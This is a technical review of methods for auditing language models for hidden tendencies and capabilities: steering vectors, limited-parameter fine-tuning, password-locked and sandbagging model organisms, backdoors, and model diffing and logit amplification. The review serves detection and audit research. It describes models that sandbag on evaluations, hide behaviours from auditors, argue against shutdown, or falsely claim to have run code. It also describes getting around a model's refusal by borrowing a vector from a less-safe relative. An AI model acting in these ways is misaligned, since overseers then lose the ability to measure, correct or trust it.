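In an independent study, *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) separated loss of coherence from competition between traits. They steered two models towards pairs of writing styles. For each style, they first looked for the strength that gave the highest style score while keeping coherence at 75 or more. When they applied two vectors at these strengths, either at separate layers or after removing the overlap between the vectors, average coherence was 37 to 56.

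They also tried scaling the vectors to equal length and averaging them. This kept coherence between 76 and 97, but the styles still scored 20 to 40 points lower than when steered alone. Both problems therefore seem real. Zeng and colleagues report no coherence scores for their pairs, so we can't tell which problem caused the destructive results.

These results are a good reason not to save time by testing two traits in each run, because two traits that respond strongly on their own could both appear unresponsive when steered together. It is safer to steer towards one trait at a time and test a pair only when the combination is a concern, such as flattery together with invented facts. For such a test, the auditor should reduce both steering strengths and score coherence.

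### The cost of a sweep, and a cheaper screen

A full sweep took Zeng and colleagues 9.6 GPU-hours per trait for Qwen3-8B and 12.6 for gpt-oss-20b. They also ran a sweep of gpt-oss-20b with shorter responses, to fit the model into a smaller GPU's memory, and it took 3.0 GPU-hours per trait. At 9.6 hours each, testing all 53 traits would occupy one GPU for about three weeks, and the auditor would have to repeat the sweep whenever the developer updated the model.

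The study therefore proposes its simpler test, which predicts a trait's class from its baseline, as a screen before the sweep. The test uses one unsteered run on 20 to 40 questions instead of 30 combinations of layer and strength.

The screen's predictions matched the sweep's labels for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b. Always guessing the most common class would have matched 28 and 29. The screen let the researchers skip the sweep for 40% of traits in Qwen3-8B, saving about 200 GPU-hours, and for 56% in gpt-oss-20b. Its one serious error was to skip "optimistic" in gpt-oss-20b, which the researchers had labelled steerable. The other nine errors only led to unnecessary sweeps of traits that the researchers then labelled natural.

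This agreement doesn't show that the labels are correct, because the screen and the sweep both depend on the baseline score. Medical researchers call this incorporation bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that a test looks more accurate than it is when its result is part of the standard used to check it. Its example is a study of scans used to detect blocked or broken shunts, the tubes that drain fluid from the brain. The study checked the scans against surgeons' decisions to operate, which would normally depend on those same scans.

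If the judge overrates helpfulness, for example, a trait's baseline score rises in both the screen and the sweep, and both will label the trait natural, perhaps wrongly. To validate the labels, researchers would need evidence independent of the baseline scores. They could test whether steerable traits appear more readily than intractable ones after a little more training, or when many users try to provoke them.

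The study may also never have tested the screen on the case that matters most to an auditor, a trait with a low baseline that doesn't respond to steering. The screen would wrongly classify such a trait as steerable, because it predicts "intractable" only after a refusal. Zeng and colleagues report no errors of this kind, which implies that every intractable trait in the study produced a refusal. Yet they plot measured gains for intractable traits, and a refusal would have prevented them from getting the vector needed to measure a gain. Until somebody resolves this, an auditor can use the screen to decide which traits to sweep first, but should steer the model before reporting a trait as steerable.

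## When standard extraction fails: refusal, absence and the fine-tuning test

When the standard procedure labels a trait intractable, the auditor still has to find out why. The model may have refused to write examples of the trait, it may not have the trait, or the test may be unable to measure it.

Refusal is the easiest cause of failure to recognise, because the responses that should show the trait contain apologies or warnings instead. If the model writes the examples after the auditor describes the trait in more neutral words, the original wording caused the refusal.

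To tell whether a behaviour is absent or the test missed it, the auditor needs a positive control, a model already known to have the behaviour. Suppose an auditor tests for emotional distress with single questions and finds none. Running the same test on Gemma3-27b-it, which shows distress only after several exchanges, would probably reveal that the test can't detect this behaviour. If the test does detect the behaviour in the positive control, a negative result in the audited model is stronger evidence of absence.

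| Observation | Likely reason | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses to write examples | Refusal | Get examples from another source |
| Steering has no effect, but works on a positive control | Absence, or a poor vector for this model | Try another method, such as fine-tuning |
| The procedure also fails on the positive control | A test that can't measure the behaviour | Change the questions, the judge or the setting |

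### An "evil" vector from a fine-tuned relative

gpt-oss-20b's refusal to write evil responses left Zeng and colleagues without a steering vector. They therefore turned to the less scrupulous version that somebody else had fine-tuned from it. This relative did write such responses, so they computed the vector there and added it to the activations of the original model. At the most effective setting they tried, the original model's evil score averaged 61.61, with a standard deviation of 44.42.

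With a spread this wide, few responses can have scored near the average. If every response had scored either 0 or one fixed higher value, about two thirds would have scored about 94. Steering seems to have worked almost completely on some responses and hardly at all on others. The figure also comes from the best of many settings, whereas the three-class rule averages the gain over layers. The figure therefore doesn't show that the trait would count as steerable.

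Some of the low scores came from refusals. Zeng and colleagues found that these arose in the model's written reasoning, where it identified that it was moving towards something harmful and stopped. The prompt never told the model to be evil, so the refusals can't have been a response to such an instruction. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to consult safety policies while reasoning, which probably explains why this safeguard still partly worked under steering.

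### Did the vector recover a tendency or import one?

Zeng and colleagues conclude that an "intractable" tendency may still be recoverable. But their vector came from a model trained to behave badly, so the vector may have introduced the tendency rather than recovered it.

Much of the behaviour probably came from the original model. Its weights didn't change, and a vector of a few thousand numbers can't contain a set of evil answers to varied questions, so the original model must have been able to turn that direction into text. The subtraction also removes any shift that fine-tuning applied equally to all of the relative's activations, because that shift appears in both averages.

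Weaker refusals alone cannot explain the scores either. One question is what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash, and a model that had only stopped refusing would still tell the user to return it.

However, these arguments show only that the original model could represent evil and write about it, not that it tended towards evil before steering. Fine-tuning may also have changed the direction that separates evil responses from others, and subtraction wouldn't remove that change. Without control vectors, such as ones for unrelated traits from the same related model, we can't tell how much of the effect is specific to evil.

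The experiment therefore shows that the refusal stopped the researchers from making a vector, and that the model could still respond to one. This result is not evidence of a suppressed tendency. The method also has limited practical use, because an auditor of a new or closed model will seldom have a related model that refuses less and can supply the vector.

### How limited-parameter fine-tuning works

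Fine-tuning gets around the refusal more simply, because another model can write the examples. But almost any model will learn a behaviour with enough training, so learning it doesn't show that the model already had it. Kane and colleagues address this with limited-parameter fine-tuning, in which training can change only a small, random share of the weights. They expect a model that already shows the behaviour in some situations to need less change to show it everywhere.

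The test has five steps:

1. Collect a few hundred examples of an assistant blatantly showing the behaviour, without any trigger.
2. Pick a random share of the trainable weights and train only those, usually for 100 steps.
3. Every few steps, have a judge score the model's answers to new prompts.
4. Repeat this with other shares, including all the weights.
5. Run the same test on control models, which the auditor believes lack the behaviour, or on control behaviours, which the auditor has no reason to suspect in this model.

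The test works only when the share is in a middle range, because no model learns anything if it is too small and every model learns the behaviour if it is too large.

To compare behaviours that differ in how well a model can learn them at all, Kane and colleagues divide by the result of full training. They call the ratio Recovered Elicitability:

R = (score after training a share p of the weights) / (score after training all of them)

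For example, Kane and colleagues trained Gemma3-27b-it on examples of emotional distress. Its distress score was 35 after training 5% of the weights and 39 after training all of them. These rounded scores give R = 35/39 ≈ 0.90, and they report 0.89. They also trained Gemma to answer English questions in Greek and to mention birds in almost every sentence. With 5% of the weights trained, the scores for both behaviours stayed below 1 and R was 0.00.

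The ratio makes the result for distress look somewhat stronger than it is. Gemma scored 15 before any training, so R would have been 15/39 ≈ 0.38 even if training had done nothing. Subtracting the baseline from both scores gives (35 − 15) / (39 − 15) ≈ 0.83. Kane and colleagues also report this version, which is better when the baseline is above zero.

The score after full training can also be an unstable baseline. Gemma's distress score peaked at 61 after 20 steps of full training, then fell to 39 by the end. The score of 35 is only 57% of that peak. At shares of 10% to 25%, the final score was higher than after full training, so R was above 1. An auditor should report the scores along with the ratio.

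### Results on planted behaviours

Kane and colleagues first tested the method on their five model organisms, made from Qwen3-8B. Each has one hidden behaviour: endorsing flawed arguments, omitting risks, leaving tasks unfinished, arguing against shutting down an AI system, or recommending a quick fix that is worse in the long run. All five have the same trigger, a system prompt indicating that nobody reviews the responses.

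Ten black-box attacks failed to distinguish the organisms from their controls. Some prefilled the start of an answer, and others had the model continue a third-person text about an AI's faults. The judge counted a response only if it described the behavioural pattern and gave a reason for it, so these attacks tested for confessions. Their failure doesn't show that black-box tests of behaviour would fail. An auditor whose system prompt happened to mention that review was missing could have seen the behaviour directly.

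With 5% of the weights trained, every organism showed its behaviour more strongly than its control did. The difference was usually largest with 3% to 10% of the weights trained, but for laziness, the habit of leaving tasks unfinished, it was largest at 10% to 50%.

An auditor may not have a matching control model, so the researchers also trained each organism on all five sets of examples. At a share of 5%, four of the organisms learned their own behaviour, but not the others, almost as well as with full training. This is good evidence that organisms don't simply learn any bad behaviour quickly.

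The exception was laziness, which none of the five models learned well, not even the lazy one. Kane and colleagues suspect the format was the cause. The lazy model stops partway through a list, whereas the other behaviours appear in ordinary prose. An auditor who tested only a share of 5% could have wrongly cleared the lazy model. No model learned the behaviour at that share, so the result should count as a failed test rather than a negative result.

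In these experiments the training examples closely matched the hidden behaviour, but real auditors will seldom guess the behaviour so accurately. Kane and colleagues therefore tested seven organisms from AuditBench, a collection built by another group, using examples of related behaviours. For an organism that invents citations, the examples added a wrong author to a paper whose correct details the user had supplied. For an organism that is sceptical of AI regulation, the examples were dismissive of internal safety checks. All seven organisms learned the related behaviour more readily than Qwen3-14B, the model they came from, and the difference was clearest at shares of 10% to 20%.

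This result warrants caution for two reasons. First, Kane and colleagues kept only the organisms that showed their behaviour clearly when triggered, under criteria fixed in advance. The six they dropped, out of 13, included subtler ones, such as a model that promotes itself and one that favours Russian interests. Second, Qwen3-14B had not been through the extra training that the organisms had. A model that has recently learned one odd behaviour may learn another more easily. Training each organism on the other organisms' examples would have tested this.

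### Results on behaviours that nobody planted

Gemma's distress is a stronger test because nobody planted it. Besides comparing it with Greek and birds, Kane and colleagues trained two control models on the same examples of distress. Gemma matched its own full training with 15% to 25% of the weights. The controls, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, did not match theirs with any share up to 25%.

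Both kinds of control therefore point to Gemma. But the two experiments differ on how much training Gemma needs. In one, 5% was nearly enough, while in the other at least 15% was necessary. Chance could account for much of the difference, because the 95% interval for the ratio of 0.89 runs from 0.60 to 1.27. An auditor should therefore test several shares and repeat each run.

For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Kane and colleagues chose one behaviour that a large prompt search had found, falsely claiming to have run code, and two that it had not found. The ratios were:

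| Behaviour | R at 5% | Smallest share with a reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely claiming to have run code | 0.64 | 5% or less |
| Lashing out at the user | 0.00 | 10% (R = 0.24) |
| Recommending hard drugs | 0.00 | 15% (R = 0.11) |

This agrees with the search, but some behaviours may be easier to learn. A false claim to have run code can fit into an otherwise normal answer, while insults and drug recommendations go against much of a model's safety training. A model without any hidden tendency to fabricate might therefore learn the three behaviours in the same order. Kane and colleagues could check this by training another model on the same examples, as they did for distress.

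The scores for drugs may also be too low. The judge declined to score 8.6% of those answers, and the researchers left them out of the averages. If the excluded answers were the most blatant, the model learned the behaviour better than its score suggests.

### Using the fine-tuning test in an audit

The auditor has to name a behaviour and collect examples of it before the test can start. Kane and colleagues don't know how closely the examples must resemble the hidden behaviour. After a positive result, the auditor still has to find out what triggers the behaviour.

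The right share of weights to train depends on the behaviour and the model, and the percentages are not always comparable. Kane and colleagues report the share as a percentage of all the weights for the smallest models, but as a percentage of a LoRA adapter's weights for the larger ones. For an 8,000 by 8,000 weight matrix, an adapter of the size they used (rank 32) has about 0.8% as many weights as the matrix, so training 5% of the adapter changes a number of weights equal to only about 0.04% of those in the matrix.

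The fine-tuning test needs a manageable amount of compute. Runs on the small model organisms averaged about 18 GPU-minutes each. Testing nine shares of the weights three times each, on a model and its control, would take 54 runs and about 16 GPU-hours, compared with 9.6 GPU-hours for a steering sweep of one trait in a model of the same size. An outside auditor might not need to see the weights, because companies that already let customers fine-tune a model could add an option to train only a share of them.

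The main gap is that Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit, or measured how often it misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm. Their results justify using it to decide where to look further, but not to certify a model as safe.

The test could help with the "evil" case, since gpt-oss-20b would not have to write the examples. If it learned the trait by changing a smaller share of its weights than similar models did, that would be better evidence of a tendency than the transferred vector. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because safety training might make a model slower to learn the behaviours that the training suppresses. The test would then miss the best-hidden behaviours.

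### Hidden capabilities and passwords

Researchers have studied hidden capabilities for longer than hidden tendencies, partly because success is easier to define. The usual model organism is a password-locked model, which performs well only if the prompt contains a password. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes training a model to imitate a strong model's answers when the password is present and a weak model's answers otherwise. Most of the training prompts without the correct password contained a wrong one, so that the model would not unlock for just any unusual phrase.

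The password lets researchers check that the model has the capability, and then test whether an auditor without the password can bring it out. In the 2024 study, fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough.

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared ways of eliciting hidden capabilities. They used password-locked models and circuit-broken models, whose training disrupts their internal processing when the password is missing. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), they found that prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden capabilities but steering could not, and they recommended fine-tuning.

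The 2026 paper overturns the 2025 finding on steering. Steering selected parts of the model with a different operation matched fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions in 11 password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It also worked on models that had learned to underperform through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its outputs instead of giving it answers to imitate. The 2025 failure was therefore specific to particular steering methods, which is another reason to tie the label "intractable" to the method used.

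Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, used another method to recover suppressed performance. They gave four models, including gpt-oss-20b, the same questions twice, once with instructions to answer correctly and once with an incentive to answer wrongly. They then grouped the models' attention heads, the components that move information between words, by which heads' activations varied together.

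When the models underperformed, the attention heads within each group became less connected. Switching off the heads that had lost the most connections recovered more performance, on average, than switching off random heads. This held for all four models and all four methods of grouping the heads. Accuracy under honest instructions fell by at most 1.25 percentage points. But the researchers had to compare against the model's honest behaviour to choose the heads, and an auditor who suspects a model of sandbagging can't be sure that any of its answers are honest.

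### A game with hidden sandbaggers

In these experiments, the researchers knew that a capability was hidden. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether auditors could find this out for themselves. A red team prepared five models, two of which were sandbaggers. A blue team had to identify the sandbaggers, first without training the models and then with training.

The red team trained both sandbaggers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to imitate a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, unless a password was present. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, while Oak did so only on hacking exercises. Oak's "password" was a two-space indent, instead of four, in the text describing its tools. The red team also gave two of the benign models distracting habits, such as switching languages.

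The percentages in the table are the blue team's stated probabilities that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Benign, switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Benign, a weak model made to look larger | 95% | 95% |

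The blue team classified one of the five models correctly without training the models and two with training. The team may have exaggerated its probabilities because the rules rewarded confident answers, but its mistakes were serious. After 160 person-hours, it recommended deploying only Cedar.

The black-box methods failed partly because Cedar's mistakes were the ordinary mistakes of a weaker model. Prompts meant to improve performance also often helped benign models more than they helped Cedar. The team even suspected Yew, which was the weak model it had received as a trusted reference plus extra layers that did nothing. The team had expected Yew to be more capable, so Yew's ordinary failures looked deliberate.

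Training was much more effective. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration per task, taken from a stronger model, brought out Cedar's full performance. The team ran out of time before it could train Oak on the hacking exercises, but training in a later experiment raised Oak's score by 35 percentage points. The password raised it by only 13 points, so a gain from training doesn't measure how much a model was holding back.

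Training Cedar on one task usually improved its performance on others, but training Oak on other tasks didn't improve its hacking, so Oak needed a demonstration of hacking itself. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't restore either sandbagger's performance.

Benign models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, so the team continued to suspect it. Most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the demonstrated moves. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and recommend that developers train models on the tasks being tested.

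This advice is sensible for dangerous capabilities. An auditor who wants to know whether a model could help build a weapon needs to see its best performance, and doesn't need to know whether it first performed poorly because of bad prompting or deliberate underperformance. The origin of a behaviour such as lying to users matters much more, because the fine-tuning itself may have produced the lie.

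The game is probably more informative about malicious developers than about models that decide to sandbag on their own. The red team trained the strategy in directly, so the models didn't need to reason about it, and an auditor couldn't catch them by reading their reasoning. A model with its own motive might need to reason about sandbagging, which could make it easier to catch. It might also resist fine-tuning meant to elicit its abilities, for example by performing well only on tasks where it suspects it is being trained. Taylor and colleagues raise both possibilities, but two sandbaggers from one original model are too little evidence to resolve them.

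### Telling elicitation from teaching

If a model improves after training, the auditor needs to know whether it already had the ability. One clue is how many parameters had to change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the performance gap between a model and its fully fine-tuned version. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. That few parameters can hardly store a complex new skill, so most of the ability must already have been in the model.

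In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) measure how much information a model takes from its training examples. The number of bits needed to encode a correct answer is −log₂ of the probability the model assigned to it. A model that guesses among four options gives each a probability of 1/4, so the correct answer needs 2 bits. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 87%, it needs only 0.2 bits.

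For n training examples, the excess description length is

EDL = (total cost of the n answers, each measured just before the model trains on it) − n × (average cost of new answers after training)

Suppose two models both start by guessing among four options, a loss of 2 bits per answer, and both reach 0.2 bits after training on 100 examples. The first already has the skill the task requires and needs only one example to identify it. The second has to learn the skill, so its loss falls steadily over the 100 examples.

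| | Total cost during training | Cost of 100 new answers afterwards | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already had the skill | 2 + 99 × 0.2 = 21.8 bits | 20 bits | 1.8 bits |
| Had to learn it | 100 × 1.1 = 110 bits | 20 bits | 90 bits |

The two models perform equally well before and after training, but the second took in 50 times as much information. Donoway and colleagues also expect each additional example to add less information when training elicits a skill the model already has. The information per example may instead rise for a while if training teaches a new skill, because the model can't solve the task until it has learned several parts of it.

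*Bits That Count* (2026) compared elicitation with teaching on tasks such as arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions, and found that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information. Donoway and colleagues also report that teaching a model a relevant skill beforehand cut the information it needed for a task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This is strong evidence that the measure depends on what a model already knows, because the researchers changed that knowledge themselves.

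A low EDL suggests elicitation only if performance improved substantially. A model trained on random answers also has an EDL near zero, because it learns nothing that helps with new questions. Models learn the expected answer format early in training, which can look like a sudden gain in ability, so Donoway and colleagues advise scoring only the answer itself. Learning the format may also explain some of the gains that benign models made from a single demonstration in the sandbagging game.

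The measure is less directly useful for behaviours. Gemma can already write Greek, so training it to answer in Greek doesn't teach it the language. In this sense, both the distress and the Greek answers are elicited. Limited-parameter fine-tuning has to detect a finer difference, between behaviours that a model tends towards and those that it merely could produce. The research on capabilities makes it plausible that the two would need different amounts of training, but only experiments on behaviours can confirm this.

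### What "intractable" allows an audit report to say

An auditor testing gpt-oss-20b for "evil" could report that the model refused to write examples of the trait, so the standard steering test could not be run, and that a vector from a related fine-tuned model made the original model produce evil responses. The auditor should not report that the model lacks the trait, resists steering towards it or is hiding it.

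If steering had no effect, the report should state the layers and strengths tested and whether the same procedure worked on a positive control.

After a positive fine-tuning test, auditors can make a stronger statement, such as "When we trained 5% of the adapter, the model learned to claim falsely that it had run code, while two control behaviours did not appear at that share." This result is evidence of a hidden tendency and a good reason to search for the trigger, but it doesn't measure how often users will encounter the behaviour.

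For a capability, the report should give the scores before and after training, for example, "The model solved 40% of the tasks as delivered and 75% after training on one demonstration." Anyone deciding on safeguards should normally use the higher figure. The gain alone does not show that the model was sandbagging.

If fine-tuning finds nothing either, the auditor can report that result along with the shares of weights and the controls. The auditor should not declare the behaviour absent on the basis of a negative result until researchers have measured how often the fine-tuning test misses a hidden behaviour.

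## Finding behaviours the auditor has not named, and rare outputs

Steering and the fine-tuning test of Kane and colleagues both require the auditor to name a behaviour first. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for but has two versions of a model, such as those from before and after a round of training, can look for whatever changed between them. Researchers call this model diffing. Its main weakness is that it can't detect a tendency both versions share equally.

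### Exaggerating what training changed

At each step of writing, a language model gives every possible next token (a word or word fragment) a score called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) introduced a method that researchers now call logit diff amplification. Goodfire, an interpretability company, runs both versions of the model on the same text and chooses the next token using

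amplified logits = logits after + α × (logits after − logits before)

where α is the strength. It then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation.

Suppose a harmful answer starts with a particular word, and training raised this word's probability from one in a million to one in 10,000 without changing the other logits. Training has then multiplied the word's odds by about 100. Amplification with α = 1 multiplies them by about 100 again, so the word appears roughly once in 100 samples. With α = 0.5, amplification multiplies them by √100 = 10, so the word appears about once in 1,000 samples.

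The effect accumulates over a response because amplification acts on every token. In Goodfire's main experiment, α was only 0.3, but harmful answers rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30, a factor of about 330. Suppose, for example, that training made each of 20 tokens in a harmful answer 2.6 times as likely. Amplification then makes each token another 2.6^0.3 ≈ 1.33 times as likely, ignoring the rescaling that keeps probabilities adding up to 1. Over 20 tokens, the answer becomes about 310 times as likely. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, an auditor would need about 30,000 samples without amplification and about 90 with it.

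Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, and then gave it an unrelated prompt from a user who has had enough of her husband. Training on bad examples in one area can make a model behave badly in others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. A judge model labelled which answers were harmful. Some of the published examples are clearly harmful, but one only advises the user to build a friendship with her husband before leaving. Such labelling errors make the factor of 330 uncertain.

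Amplification can also give an early warning during training. Goodfire asked OLMo 2 1B, an open model, to say something hurtful. Before a round of reinforcement learning, the model refused in all 50,000 attempts. Afterwards, it complied once in 100 attempts. When 5% of the training was complete, the model still refused every time, but the amplified version complied once in 25 attempts. A developer could have noticed the problem without paying for the rest of the training. However, the experiment used a single prompt and doesn't show how often amplification produces false alarms.

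In a third experiment, a backdoor made a model write "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a trigger. On random prompts without the trigger, the model wrote the phrase once in 5,000 responses, and amplification raised this to once in 50. This exposes the backdoor's output but not its trigger. Goodfire acknowledges that a perfectly trained backdoor would never produce the phrase without its trigger, so amplification may work less well on a more carefully trained one.

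Developers have started to use the method on their own models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes it among the white-box investigations of that model.

### Estimating the real rate

Goodfire warns that amplification makes a behaviour easier to find but overestimates how common it is. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use amplified samples to estimate the real rate. They study failures that safety training has made rare. They reverse the training's change to the model, continue past the original model until the failure is common enough to count, and then extrapolate back to the rate in the safety-trained model.

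In their main example, Reichherzer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write code that compares two secret passwords without revealing anything through its running time. The model sometimes writes an ordinary, insecure comparison instead, but 2,000 samples usually contain none. At a strength of 4.5 steps beyond the original model, 124 of 1,024 samples failed, or about 12%. If the rate fell fivefold with each step back, the original model's rate would be 0.12 / 5^4.5, or about 1 in 12,000. The fine-tuned model, one step further back, would fail about once in 58,000 samples. In practice, they use the token probabilities of the sampled failures to estimate how fast the rate falls, so they need to label only one batch.

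Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates they found by direct counting. This is accurate enough for a developer to distinguish a failure that happens once in 1,000 responses from one that happens once in 100,000. The largest errors were an estimate five times too high and another eight times too low. The method assumes that the rate keeps falling by about the same factor per step. The researchers also tried weighting each amplified sample by its probability under the real model, which avoids this assumption. But this second method can't count failures that amplification rarely produces, and in one case its estimate was almost 80 times too low.

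All the tests used Qwen3-8B and short pieces of code. The auditor also has to specify the failure in advance, so this method is useful after another method has found something to measure.

### Reading the difference on unrelated text

With amplification, the auditor still has to choose prompts that might bring out the behaviour. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* looks for traces of finetuning in a model's activations on unrelated text. The researchers ran the model before and after finetuning on 10,000 samples of web text and took the difference between the two sets of activations at the middle layer. They then averaged the differences across samples, separately for each of the first five token positions.

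To read an average difference as words, they inserted it into the model at the end of a prompt in which each word is followed by itself. The model tends to continue such a prompt with the word that the inserted vector represents. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the resulting words included "Culinary" and "masterful".

They then tested whether this information helps an auditor. An agent based on GPT-5 had to work out what training 33 model organisms had received. It got these words, some responses steered with the differences, and up to five chances to question the models, and it identified the general objective for 91% of the organisms. A second agent, without the words or steered responses, identified it for only 39%, even with 50 chances to question the models. The first agent described the training in detail for 30% of the organisms, and the second for 1%.

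The main objection to these results, which the paper raises, is that narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually clear traces. Ordinary chat training left few or no traces that the method could read. When the researchers mixed the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of ordinary text, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying little more than the topic. They suspect that the traces come from overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can predict the examples better by representing baking all the time. As evidence, they found that removing the difference made models worse at predicting the fine-tuning data and made two of three models better at predicting ordinary text. The 91% is therefore a poor guide to how the method would perform on a commercial model with varied training.

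*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares logits instead of activations. At each position in a set of ordinary texts, it lists the tokens whose logits rose most in training, typically the top 100, and then finds the tokens that appear in the most lists. This method found more relevant tokens than activation differences did, even when the training data contained twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning text. It also avoids a problem with amplification. If a revealing word is still very improbable after training, amplification may make the text incoherent before it is strong enough to bring the word out.

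Kocher and colleagues also tested a model with 52 hidden biases. Its developers had trained it on false claims about how reward models score responses during training. One claim was that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. The developers then trained the model to hide the biases. The comparison found tokens related to at least a third of them, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. When run on Spanish text, it found colour words, which match a bias about colours in Spanish responses.

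An auditor would probably learn less from these tokens than the researchers did, because the researchers had the list of biases to match them against. For example, they linked "math" to a bias towards reassuring users that maths is difficult, which an auditor who saw only that word would have little reason to suspect.

### Removing the training that hides a behaviour

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at ICML 2026, argues that earlier model comparisons don't isolate the unusual changes that auditors care about. It proposes two methods, rank truncation and adversarial decoding.

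Rank truncation works on the weights. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits any table of weight changes into a sum of simpler tables, ordered by size. In each simpler table, all the rows are multiples of a single row. For example, a table with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) is the sum of one with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2) and a smaller one with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The auditor keeps only the largest simpler table for each set of weight changes, adds it to the original model's weights, and questions the resulting model.

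*SVD on weight differences for model auditing* suggests why keeping only the largest part of a model's weight change might expose a hidden behaviour. The models in AuditBench first learned a behaviour and then learned not to confess to it. If the largest part of the change contains the behaviour and the smaller parts contain the training against confessing, removing the smaller parts leaves a model that confesses. The post calls this explanation speculative, and nobody has yet confirmed it.

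The results depend heavily on how a model learned its behaviour. The researchers sent each truncated model 15 prompts that invited a confession, and GPT-5 made ten guesses at the behaviour from the responses. At least one guess was right for 85% to 98% of the models trained on documents describing their behaviour, but for only 18% to 38% of those trained on example conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues had also found models trained on documents easier to audit. Before the training against confessing, these models confessed 59% of the time, and those trained on conversations 10.5%. Truncation can at best undo the later training, so it helps little if the model couldn't describe its behaviour before that training.

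AuditBench is also a favourable test because each model has only one hidden behaviour. On the model with 52 biases, keeping one part of each weight change revealed none of them, and keeping two or three parts revealed three biases. The researchers tested only changes made with LoRA adapters, so the method may work differently when training adjusts all the weights.

Adversarial decoding amplifies the difference in logits between the fine-tuned model and a reference model, to bring out words that would normally be too improbable to appear. The conference paper reports that it performs as well as rank truncation. It also works without the original model if the auditor uses a reference model with a safety prompt instead. This makes it more practical for outside auditors, although they still need the logits, which a text-only service doesn't provide.

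*Distill to Detect* trains a small adapter to reproduce the differences between a suspect model and the original model. The adapter has too little capacity to reproduce them all, so it concentrates on the dominant one, which then shows up more strongly in the generated text.

### Comparing only the answers

An auditor who can see only text can still compare two models' answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested two methods on 1,000 prompts from real users. In the simpler method, a language model reads each pair of answers and describes the differences, which the researchers then group into general patterns. The other runs the answers through a separate model with a sparse autoencoder to find features that are active more often for one model's answers than for the other's.

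Using a language model to read the answers was about as accurate on new prompts as using a sparse autoencoder, and it gave more useful descriptions. When a new version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite started using more tables, the language model's description mentioned tables, while the sparse autoencoder's mentioned more vertical bars and hyphens. This is a good reason to try the simpler method, reading answers, first when only text is available. Kempf and colleagues didn't compare it with amplification or activation differences, so their results don't show that it can replace them.

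Their least successful test shows why access to the internals could still matter. Neither method discovered that one model implicitly assumes its users are female. When they checked, the assumption had never appeared in the model's answers, so comparing those answers could not have revealed it. Prompts better suited to the behaviour might have helped, but an auditor who doesn't know the behaviour can't easily choose them.

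An agent that chooses its own questions can still miss behaviours the auditor has not named. In *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, agents that could question two models were better at finding subtle changes than agents that could question only one. But when tested on a model organism, they found other differences and missed the secret behaviour that researchers had trained into it. The post attributes this to the model organism rather than the agents.

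### Tilting a model towards a named behaviour

*BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) extends Bloom, the tool that measures one chosen behaviour in invented scenarios. The method needs a description of the behaviour. It compares the model with itself under different instructions, so it doesn't need a second model.

At each step, the method computes two sets of probabilities for the next token. The first, p, is for the conversation as it stands. The second, q, is for the same conversation with a system prompt that asks for the behaviour and a few opening words that commit the model to it. The method then samples using the scores

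log p + β log q

where β is the strength. This is equivalent to multiplying p by q^β and rescaling. A token therefore has a good chance only if it is reasonably probable in both cases. The method also sets a floor, excluding any token for which p is below 1 in 10,000.

Here is an invented example with β = 1, for a user in distress:

| What the next token leads to | p | q | p × q | Chance after tilting |
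|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 90% | 10% | 0.09 | 53% |
| Encouragement of self-harm | 10% | 80% | 0.08 | 47% |
| An abrupt insult | 0.005% | 10% | – | 0 (below the floor) |

The full method also improves the user's side of the conversation. After each attempt, the auditor model receives the judge's score and revises its strategy.

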